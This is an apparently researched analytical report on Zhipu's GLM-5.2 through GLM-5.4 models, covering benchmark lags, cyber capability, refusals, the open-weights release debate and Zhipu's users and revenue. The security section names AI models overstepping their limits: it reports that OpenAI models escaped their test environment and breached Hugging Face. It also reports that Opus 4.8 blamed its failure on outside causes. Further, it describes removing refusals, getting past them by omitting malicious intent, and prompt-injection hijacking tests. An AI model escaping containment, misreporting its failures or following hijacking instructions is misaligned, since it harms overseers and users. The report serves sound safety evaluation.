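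The broad indexes show a lag about twice as long as Artificial Analysis' index does. The pattern was similar for Kimi K3, a larger open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. The proposed explanation is that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

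That is probably right, but PortBench is a coding test too, and GLM-5.2 did badly on it. A model can be close to the leaders on well-known coding tests but further behind on one like PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI has seen.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of the best-known measures, had no estimate for GLM-5.2 by August. METR, an American research organisation, estimates an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the agent completes half the time. The last Chinese model it had added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. METR has limited staff time, and it can test an open model on its private tasks only if a hosting company runs the model without keeping data. It also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

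If time horizons double every four months, as scaling01 estimates for software engineering, a model six months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long as the leading model can ($2^{-6/4} \approx 0.35$).

### Do benchmarks flatter open models?

In *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the model's benchmark scores as an upper limit, because he thinks nearly everything about an open model except its price and speed tends to be worse than its benchmarks suggest. He also believes that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 on Claude's answers, and that models trained this way do well on common tasks and worse on unusual ones. He estimates that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. This estimate is favourable to GLM-5.2 because it leaves out Anthropic's Mythos-class models and doesn't count features GLM-5.2 lacks, such as image input.

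PortBench supports him, as do GLM-5.2's lower rankings on several tests that developers are less likely to train for. But CAISI's overall result, which should be harder to inflate than the scores in a launch chart, is still within his range. The scores that were too high were mainly those that put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

Some developers who had used the model disagreed with him. Jeremy Howard, a well-known machine-learning researcher, found GLM-5.2 at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and praised its judgement and its handling of long contexts. Another developer, Michał Wadas, asked GLM-5.2 to set up custom error pages on a cluster of servers. It succeeded in two hours for $7.32, whereas Opus 4.8 had failed the day before and attributed the failure to outside causes. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because GLM-5.2 found Claude's abandoned attempt in the project's history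 and used it to rule out approaches.

Others were less happy. One developer complained that GLM-5.2 was excellent at puzzle-like programming problems but struggled with real ones, ignored basic instructions, and cost him more than Opus 4.8 once he counted his own time. Another, posting as Theo, pointed out that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on their medium settings were smarter and also cheaper, because GLM-5.2 uses so many tokens.

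The most informative report in Mowshowitz's collection came from a user who asks models to write a JavaScript engine, the program that runs the code on web pages, and checks it with more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 was by far the best open model but ranked 12th overall, behind versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. It wrote good code but prioritized poorly over a very long context.

These are all individual users' experiences, mostly from the first week, and people who are surprised by a model are more likely to post about it. But they help explain how Howard and CAISI could both be right. A developer may see no difference from Opus 4.8 on jobs of an hour or two, but a large one when rewriting a whole program.

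### Was the gap closing?

Epoch's table gives scores for GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's three previous models on the same version of the index, so it is the best record of how the gap changed up to June.

| Zhipu's model | Released | Score | Best American score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 143.8 | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10.9 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.5 | 155.9 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.4 |
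| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.7 | 157.9 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 8.6 |

Zhipu gained about nine points in six months, while the strongest American models gained between six and seven. Most of the catching up came with GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 was better than GLM-5.1, but GPT-5.5 Pro came out between the two releases, and the gap grew slightly. Because the confidence intervals are wide, the overall fall in the gap from 10.9 to 8.6 points is at most weak evidence that Zhipu was catching up.

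The gap is hard to convert from points into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, in September 2024. At that rate, 8.6 points equals a little over seven months. But shortly before GLM-5.2's release, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been only four months behind since January 2026, with a similar average gap of 8 points. The frontier must have been moving faster than usual that spring, so a similar gap in points amounted to fewer months.

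Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. By that standard, GLM-5.2 was a fairly ordinary Chinese model that kept pace with the American frontier but did not catch up.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, saw faster progress. It estimated that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But a percentage gap can shrink just because both sides are approaching the maximum score, as they have in mathematics.

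#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which followed on 14 August, has the same base model, and Zhipu attributes every gain to further training of the kind that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Zhipu tested both models for the release:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 (office workflows) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
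| PostTrainBench | 31.7 | 39.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating) | 1508 | 1769 |

The GDPval-AA ratings imply that GLM-5.3 would win 82% of comparisons with GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis reports that on Zhipu's private coding test, GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% of the tasks with about 50,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.2 solved 23.4% with 96,000.

GLM-5.2 scored 13 on the original SWE-Marathon test in June and 19.4 on version 1.1. Comparing GLM-5.3's 42.5 with the June score would therefore exaggerate its gain by more than six points.

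Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on 18 August, when GLM-5.2 had 53. GLM-5.3's score matched that of Kimi K3, which had ranked between Opus 4.8, from 28 May, and Fable 5, from 9 June, when it entered the index in July. GLM-5.3's lag was therefore roughly 2.2 to 2.6 months, down from 3.4 for GLM-5.2. A small revision of the index in August makes this comparison approximate, but the lag fairly clearly shrank.

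GLM-5.3 made this much progress without a new base model, which suggests that a good part of GLM-5.2's shortfall in agent work came from how Zhipu had trained it for tasks. Such training is quicker to fix than a model's size or general knowledge. The gains were uneven, however. On one of the professional-work tests on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4%, below Kimi K3 (12.2%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (10.6%).

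#### GLM-5.4 and the end of 2026

On 23 November, GLM-5.4 appeared in the Coding Plan. Unlike GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, it accepts images as input, and it keeps the million-token context window. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) quotes an employee as saying that Zhipu had spent three months increasing the model's size and scaling up its "Loop Transformer" approach. A transformer of this kind sends each token through some of the same layers more than once, which adds computation per token without adding parameters.

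Zhipu had not published the parameter count or any benchmark results when TechNode reported the launch. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the strongest American models. Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests in its index, so GLM-5.3's August score of 60 can't be compared with theirs. The lag on that index shrank between June and August, but it is unclear whether it has grown again since.

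GLM-5.4 can be checked against three forecasts. Tang Jie said in June that Zhipu would have a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos within the year, and Mowshowitz said he would bet against Zhipu matching Fable 5 by then. scaling01 extended Zhipu's trend on Epoch's index and projected that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 31 December 2026, with a range from late October to late April. If the December date is right, Zhipu will match Mythos Preview almost nine months after Anthropic announced it in April.

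## What are the security risks of releasing the model's weights?

GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as the best American models of February 2026, and it helps with most technical tasks unless the request is openly malicious. Zhipu cannot take the weights back or stop people from removing the refusals that remain. However, the model tends to get stuck partway through long attacks, and there seems to be no public report of a real attack that used it. Defenders have already found the model useful. Zhipu has since become more cautious, delaying GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and holding back GLM-5.4's until it finishes its safety work.

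### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the weights and run the model in private. A US directive led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, but no government could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

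Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the published weights retain this training. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model on examples of complying with such requests. They can also try "abliteration", which means finding and removing the internal activity associated with refusal. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cautions that abliteration may not work on the largest models and often makes them worse.

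*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured how much more dangerous models become when someone removes their safeguards. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and cyber tasks. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models. GLM-5.2 is larger than any of these models, but CAISI did not test a version without refusals, so CAISI's safeguard results only show how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

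### How good is GLM-5.2 at hacking?

CAISI ran two cybersecurity tests on the model. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that takes advantage of the flaw). CTF-Archive is a set of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

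| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached a fifth of the checkpoints, which doesn't mean it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws. Each flaw has up to 16 checkpoints, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. The test also gives the model the location of each flaw, so it doesn't measure how well GLM-5.2 finds unknown ones.

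CAISI combined these results with those of two older tests and found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. For overall capability, it found a lag of six months. As in its other capability tests, CAISI ran the American models without their public filters.

AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. This held at all four difficulty levels, though only eight tasks were at the expert level. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

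GLM-5.2 did less well on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got about as far as Opus 4.5. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

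Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same weakness. Irregular ran the model on three sets of tasks:

- **Atomic Tasks** are self-contained technical problems. GLM-5.2 solved three that required several steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed.
- **CyScenarioBench** simulates attacks with several stages. GLM-5.2 solved none, although it often completed the first stage or two.
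- **FrontierCyber** asks for open-ended research into flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 solved none of these either, but some of its partial work was relevant to real research.

Irregular does not give the number of tasks in each set, so these results can't be turned into success rates. It judged GLM-5.2 to be in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. The other three models all did better on CyScenarioBench.

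Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often a long attack succeeds. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 32 steps in about 19% of attempts ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). At 98% per step, it succeeds about 52% of the time. GLM-5.2 could therefore be able to use nearly all the techniques an attack needs and still rarely finish one alone. A skilled person who steps in when it gets stuck would succeed much more often with it, but neither AISI nor Irregular reports testing this.

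### What does the model refuse?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, and still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreak often made the answers less detailed, so it might not have helped an attacker much even when it worked.

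But GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test for refusals. These tasks have no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same kind of work legitimately. The model seems to react more to how a request is worded than to what it involves, so an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose.

This may explain why hackers gave a different account. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint says that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Some found that they only had to claim they were protecting their own company. That claim makes an openly malicious request ambiguous, and CAISI found that the model helped with ambiguous requests.

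GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 even though it would not help anyone make a weapon.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more capable model that refuses.

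CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models without added filters, as people would run them on their own servers. Zhipu may filter requests to its own API, so these results may not apply to it.

### Can outsiders hijack it?

Hijacking puts the model's own user at risk. An outsider hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its job. It might send private files to a stranger.

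CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, choosing the best one for each situation, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, all Chinese, but not for as long as the closed American models.

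The second comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, with five runs per model. But it resembles what a determined attacker could do. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and practise on a private copy until an attack works, and no provider would see the failed attempts.

### How defenders have used it

In *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested whether models could find a common flaw in web applications, in which a program shows a record without checking whether the person requesting it is allowed to see it. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents for each real flaw it found.

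These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model would score 39% if half of its reports were correct and it found 32% of all the flaws.

GLM-5.2 and Claude ran in different software, so the result isn't a clean comparison between them. With Semgrep's own software, which directs a model to the relevant parts of the code, Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. Semgrep also warned that this was one task, one set of programs and one run. Its later audit, *Grounded or Gamed?*, shows that a single run can mislead, because the extra flaws some models found appeared in only one or two of five runs. The leading closed models reported fewer flaws, but nearly always the same ones.

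Graphistry, which makes software for investigating security incidents, tested how well AI models investigate them. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, the best result for an open-weight model, and tied some closed models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran in Graphistry's software. Like Semgrep's test, this one shows that GLM-5.2 can help a security team, but it provides little evidence of how well the model could carry out an attack.

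The best-known defensive use followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, including GLM-5.2. AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI to go through more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions.

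Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. The company advised others to have a capable model that they can run themselves ready before an attack, but stressed that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

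The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which escaped from their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face needed a model that would do the analysis and that it could run privately. It published no comparison with other models, so the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis than an unfiltered closed model would have been. Open Source For You (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that relaxes the restrictions for approved security teams. That helps with blocked requests, but Hugging Face would still have to send its data to OpenAI.

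### Have attackers used it?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of investigators tracing an attack to a GLM model. The forum posts that Axios described show interest in misusing GLM-5.2, but not an attack. Baker said much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good.

Attackers use other open models. In August, the Israeli security company Dream described a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that suspected Chinese hackers ran it with open-source models. The Center for AI Safety cites Taiwanese researchers who say that Chinese state-sponsored groups mostly use DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and refuses fewer requests. Some of these groups have also used Claude Code and ChatGPT.

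The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is safe. Anthropic (2026) had records showing how a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a state spy each used AI against multiple victims. No company has such records when an attacker runs GLM-5.2 privately, and investigators often can't tell from the attack which model was used.

### Should Zhipu have released the weights?

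Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a huge model during an emergency and most hospitals don't.

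The risk also depends largely on what GLM-5.2 gave attackers that they didn't already have. Stronger closed models were available, and their safeguards were far from perfect. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that most attackers they observed could get models to help without sophisticated tricks, and that an attacker's skill made a large difference to the results. The main new advantages of GLM-5.2 were low cost and privacy. The provider of a closed model can fix a weakness or ban an attacker once it notices the problem.

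AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That delay would give defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the delay is getting shorter. It also only protects organisations that install the fixes.

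A test of GLM-5.2 as released may also understate the risk, because people can train the weights further. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 this way, by having the model practise finding flaws. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* quotes Zhipu as saying that these skills "developed faster than we expected" and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. A government could afford such training, though few criminal groups could.

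Releasing GLM-5.2 seems defensible on this evidence, because the model was weaker than closed models already on sale, rarely finished a long attack, and soon proved useful to defenders. Releasing GLM-5.3 is harder to justify. Zhipu reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills had prompted international warnings in April. The two scores may come from different settings, but they suggest that anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking skill less than five months later.

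*Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes that developers assess each model's risks and use the results to decide how open to make it. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models reportedly did not cover open ones in August, according to The Next Web. Stanford's Graham Webster notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

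The comparison with Chinese models also affected the American debate. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued after the Hugging Face attack that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is a reasonable complaint about filters that block defenders, but a less convincing case for removing all safeguards, because a closed model that is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 could do more harm without them.

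### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.4

Zhipu changed its approach with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety testing. At first, it gave only selected security partners access to the model's cyber capabilities, in controlled environments. Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It argued that an open world also needs "an open shield", but admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights.

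The weights came out in late August, with a stricter licence than GLM-5.2's. Hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue must now pass a security review by Zhipu. This may make the largest services safer, but criminals running their own copies are unlikely to follow the licence.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November but will publish the weights only after it has finished making the model safer, Mynavi News reports, and by 24 November it had set no date. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* suggests a commercial motive, because customers who want GLM-5.4 now have to pay Zhipu for a subscription. The financial technology company Revolut, for example, had 2,000 engineers using GLM-5.3 on its own servers but cannot run GLM-5.4 there.

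Zhipu benefits from the delay, but its safety concerns look at least partly genuine. It is losing sales by keeping GLM-5.4 out of its paid API until the safety evaluation is complete. It also published GLM-5.3's weights about when it had promised, and those of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on the first day. Extra refusal training will have little effect once people can remove it, so the delay will help most if Zhipu and its partners use the time to find and fix flaws that GLM-5.4 could exploit.

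## What does the figure of nearly 7 million API users mean?

The figure is the number of accounts that people and companies have opened on Zhipu's developer platform, including inactive and non-paying ones. Probably only a minority pay. The count leaves out everyone who uses GLM models through another company or on their own hardware. Revenue grew much faster than the number of accounts in 2026, and the platform earned more in August alone than in the whole first half of the year.

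### Registered, active and paying users

An active user is a registered user who has sent a request within some period, such as the past day or month, and a paying user is one who has spent money. One person can hold several accounts, and a company with 500 programmers may need only one.

Some of the registered users that TechNode (2026) reported may have signed up to buy the Coding Plan but been unable to, because Zhipu restricted sales until 31 July.

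The best evidence on paying users is from March. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that the platform then had over 4 million registered users and that more than 242,000 developers, about 6% of that total, paid for the Coding Plan. The Claw Plan, a separate subscription for running agents, gained 400,000 subscribers within 20 days of its launch that month. If nobody bought both, subscribers made up about 16% of registered users. This excludes customers who pay by the token, and Zhipu doesn't seem to have published their number.

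Some reports confuse registered accounts with paying customers. In late 2025, the news site Parameter reported that the platform had more than 2.7 million "paying customers" but only 150,000 Coding Plan users. The larger number almost certainly refers to registered accounts, because the platform had only about 3 million users in total at the start of 2026.

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives growth rates for paying users but no totals. From the start of the year to the end of August, the number of users rose by 144% and the number of daily active paying users rose by 603%. Daily active paying users therefore nearly tripled as a share of all users (7.03 / 2.44 ≈ 2.9).

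### How fast did the number grow?

| Date in 2026 | Users | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 3.0 million | Worked back from the 144% rise | Zhipu's half-year results |
| March | Over 4 million | Registered users | CnTechPost |
| 30 June | Over 5.8 million | Enterprise and developer users | Zhipu's half-year results |
| Early July | About 5 million | Registered API users, implied by later growth | TechNode |
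| About 10 August | Nearly 7 million | Registered API users | TechNode |
| 31 August | Over 7.4 million | Enterprise and developer users | Zhipu's half-year results |

The figure of 5 million users in early July conflicts with the 5.8 million Zhipu had on 30 June, unless the two counts cover different groups. LatePost, the original source of the August report, may have compared the new total with an old one. If growth was steady between March and June, the platform passed 5 million in late May.

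The August report implies two million new users in about five weeks, or 400,000 a week. By Zhipu's own figures, it gained 1.6 million in the nine weeks from 30 June to 31 August, or about 180,000 a week. That is still faster than the roughly 140,000 a week between March and June, so sign-ups did speed up in the summer, but by much less than the report implies.

Zhipu's figures for June and August use the same wording and appear in the same document, so they are the safest to compare. 第一财经's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026) reports that the count had passed 10 million "developers" by 17 November and compares it with the roughly 10 million programmers in China. That comparison is misleading, because the platform has users in more than 200 countries and an account isn't the same as a programmer. Comparing the count with a chatbot's weekly users would be just as misleading.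 A fair comparison needs another company's number of registered API accounts.

### What the count leaves out

The 23,000 enterprise customers were only 0.3% of the nearly 7 million accounts, but one large company can use more tokens than many thousands of hobbyists. Average daily use by Zhipu's ten largest customers by revenue rose 98-fold between the start of the year and late August, while the platform's total token use rose about 40-fold. Zhipu seems to have become more dependent on a few big customers even as it gained millions of small ones.

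Many people also use GLM models without a Zhipu account. OpenRouter, for example, lets developers reach models from many companies through one account. Zhipu says that during an anonymous test in August, GLM-5.3-Flash processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days across OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode.

Anonymous test models on OpenRouter are usually free, so that total may be a poor measure of how many people would pay. A model's share of OpenRouter tokens, including GLM-5.2's, also doesn't reliably indicate its number of users, because a few agents running all day can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. The ranking can change within days, as it did when GLM-5.3-Flash rose to first place.

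In a count up to 2 November, GLM models accounted for over 60% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on Databricks, a platform companies use for data and AI work. This is better evidence of business use than the number of API users, but it covers only one platform and leaves out closed models.

Zhipu earns money from some of this outside use. In October, Amazon's cloud business began selling access to GLM-5.3 and sharing the revenue with Zhipu, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3在亞馬遜上架 開啟海外收入分成合作模式*. Zhipu has a similar agreement with Alibaba's cloud business. Such sales could become important to Zhipu, as Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google. Zhipu's sales through cloud companies would add to its revenue but not necessarily to its number of registered users.

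### Was Zhipu earning at a rate of $2 billion a year?

Reports in 2026 gave these figures for Zhipu's annualised recurring revenue (ARR):

| Date | ARR | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | $250 million | API, from Zhipu's management |
| July | $1 billion | Unnamed sources |
| About 10 August | $2 billion | Someone in the investment world; Zhipu denied it |
| 31 August | $1.6 billion | Developer platform, from August's revenue |
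| 31 August | $2 billion | Developer platform, from one week's revenue |
| 16 September | $1.8 billion | Whole company, from Zhipu's management |

The March figure comes from an earnings call summarised in Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). The July figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, whose report appears in 东方财富网's *智谱 ARR 达到10 亿美元 半年增长 15 倍* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to the report. 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) gives the monthly figure for August, and 贾's *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (2026) also gives the weekly one. The September figure is weaker evidence because it comes from an investor's column, 东方财富网's *刚刚，智谱更新了ARR*.

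The $2 billion annualized revenue figure that circulated around 10 August was probably too high at the time. Revenue for the whole of August annualized to $1.6 billion, and it seems to have risen during the month, so the rate on 10 August was probably lower still. Zhipu's denial looks more accurate than the suggestion from a person close to the company that the true number might be higher. By the end of the month, a single week's revenue did reach an annual rate of $2 billion. But the whole company's ARR was $1.8 billion in mid-September, so that week may have been unusually good.

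An ARR of $1.6 billion means the platform earned about $133 million in August. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* puts its revenue for the entire first half at $122.8 million. Both figures can be right if most of the growth came late. If revenue had grown steadily between the ARR figures for January, March and July, the first half would have brought in roughly $150 million. The shortfall suggests that revenue jumped around the end of June, shortly after GLM-5.2's release, or that the July figure was somewhat too high.

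ARR is also less dependable for Zhipu than for a company with long contracts. 贾 points out that Zhipu recorded 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a single point in time, mostly as customers used the service, and that these customers have not committed to continuing. 虎嗅网's *智谱AI上半年营收暴增400% 收入结构转向MaaS API 毛利率提升至24.6%* (2026) describes the ARR as inflated because customers can easily switch models. They can also change providers and keep using GLM-5.2, which at least eight other companies were hosting within days of its release.

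### Why 160 yuan per user is misleading

LatePost calculated that Zhipu earned about 160 yuan a month per registered user. The figure follows from an ARR of $2 billion, 7 million users and an exchange rate of 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Zhipu's half-year results:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 6.72}{12 \times 7{,}000{,}000} = 160$$

Using the $1.6 billion reported at the end of August, the result is 128 yuan. Either average would be impressive, but hardly any users pay close to it. Most accounts probably pay nothing, and the big customers pay far more.

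Subscriptions can't account for most of the revenue. If 6% of the 7 million users subscribed to the Coding Plan, the same share as in March, and all 420,000 of them chose the Pro tier at 538 yuan a month, they would pay 226 million yuan a month, a quarter of the roughly 896 million yuan the platform earned in August. This is only a rough guide because the real subscribers are spread over cheaper and more expensive tiers.

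The half-year accounts support this. Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* notes that platform revenue includes coding services as well as API sales. Companies normally record subscription revenue gradually over the period it covers, and Zhipu recorded only about 10% of its revenue this way. If that includes the Coding Plan, subscriptions brought in at most 99 million yuan in the first half, or 12% of platform revenue. Most of the rest would have come from customers who pay by usage.

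Average revenue per user would therefore be a poor basis for a forecast. Another million free accounts might add almost no revenue, and losing one large customer could reduce revenue a lot while barely changing the user count.

### How much of the revenue does Zhipu keep?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for Zhipu are mainly computing fees. These direct costs do not include research or training new models.

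| First half of the year, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and API revenue | 29.1 | 825.2 |
| Platform and API gross profit | −0.1 | 202.9 |
| Platform and API gross margin | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Total revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| Total cost of sales | 95.5 | 702.3 |
| Total gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% |

The platform's margin rose from zero to about 25%. Zhipu's total margin still fell by nearly half, because the platform grew quickly and installing models on customers' own machines, which had been more profitable, now makes up only 13.5% of revenue. The margin on those installations also fell, from 59.1% to 37.9%.

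LatePost reported that the gross margin could reach 50–60% in ideal conditions. This presumably requires keeping the chips busy nearly all the time, but a company has to pay for enough computing to meet peak demand. The 24.6% figure is also an average for January to June, so it leaves out the price rise at the end of July and most of the savings from the Chinese chips that Zhipu added over the summer.

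Zhipu says its cost per token fell by 80% from the start of the year. If that cut applied to every token and prices stayed the same, the platform's 2025 margin of 18.9% would have risen to about 84%. Even LatePost's ideal case for the margin is far below this. Probably either the saving applies to only some of Zhipu's traffic, or customers now pay less per token on average.

Zhipu's profitability could depend on whether the margin is nearer 25% or 50%. In the first half it spent 2.41 billion yuan on research, marketing and administration, or 4.82 billion at an annual rate. At August's rate, platform revenue would be about 10.75 billion yuan a year, so Zhipu would need a gross margin of about 45% to cover those costs. At 24.6%, it would fall about 2.2 billion yuan short. Research spending is likely to rise, which would raise the margin it needs.

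Zhipu's reported first-half loss fell by 12.1%, largely because an accounting charge connected with its pre-listing investors almost disappeared. Without that charge and the cost of share awards, the loss grew by 12.1%, to 1.96 billion yuan. 虎嗅网 also notes that research cost more than eight times the gross profit. Zhipu can sustain such losses for some time because it raised about $5 billion in September.

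### What customers pay

At launch, GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, Artificial Analysis reports. Input cached from an earlier request cost $0.26 per million tokens, because the model doesn't have to process it again. GLM-5 launched in February at $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, according to a Hugging Face post also titled *GLM-5*, so prices rose by about 40% in four months.

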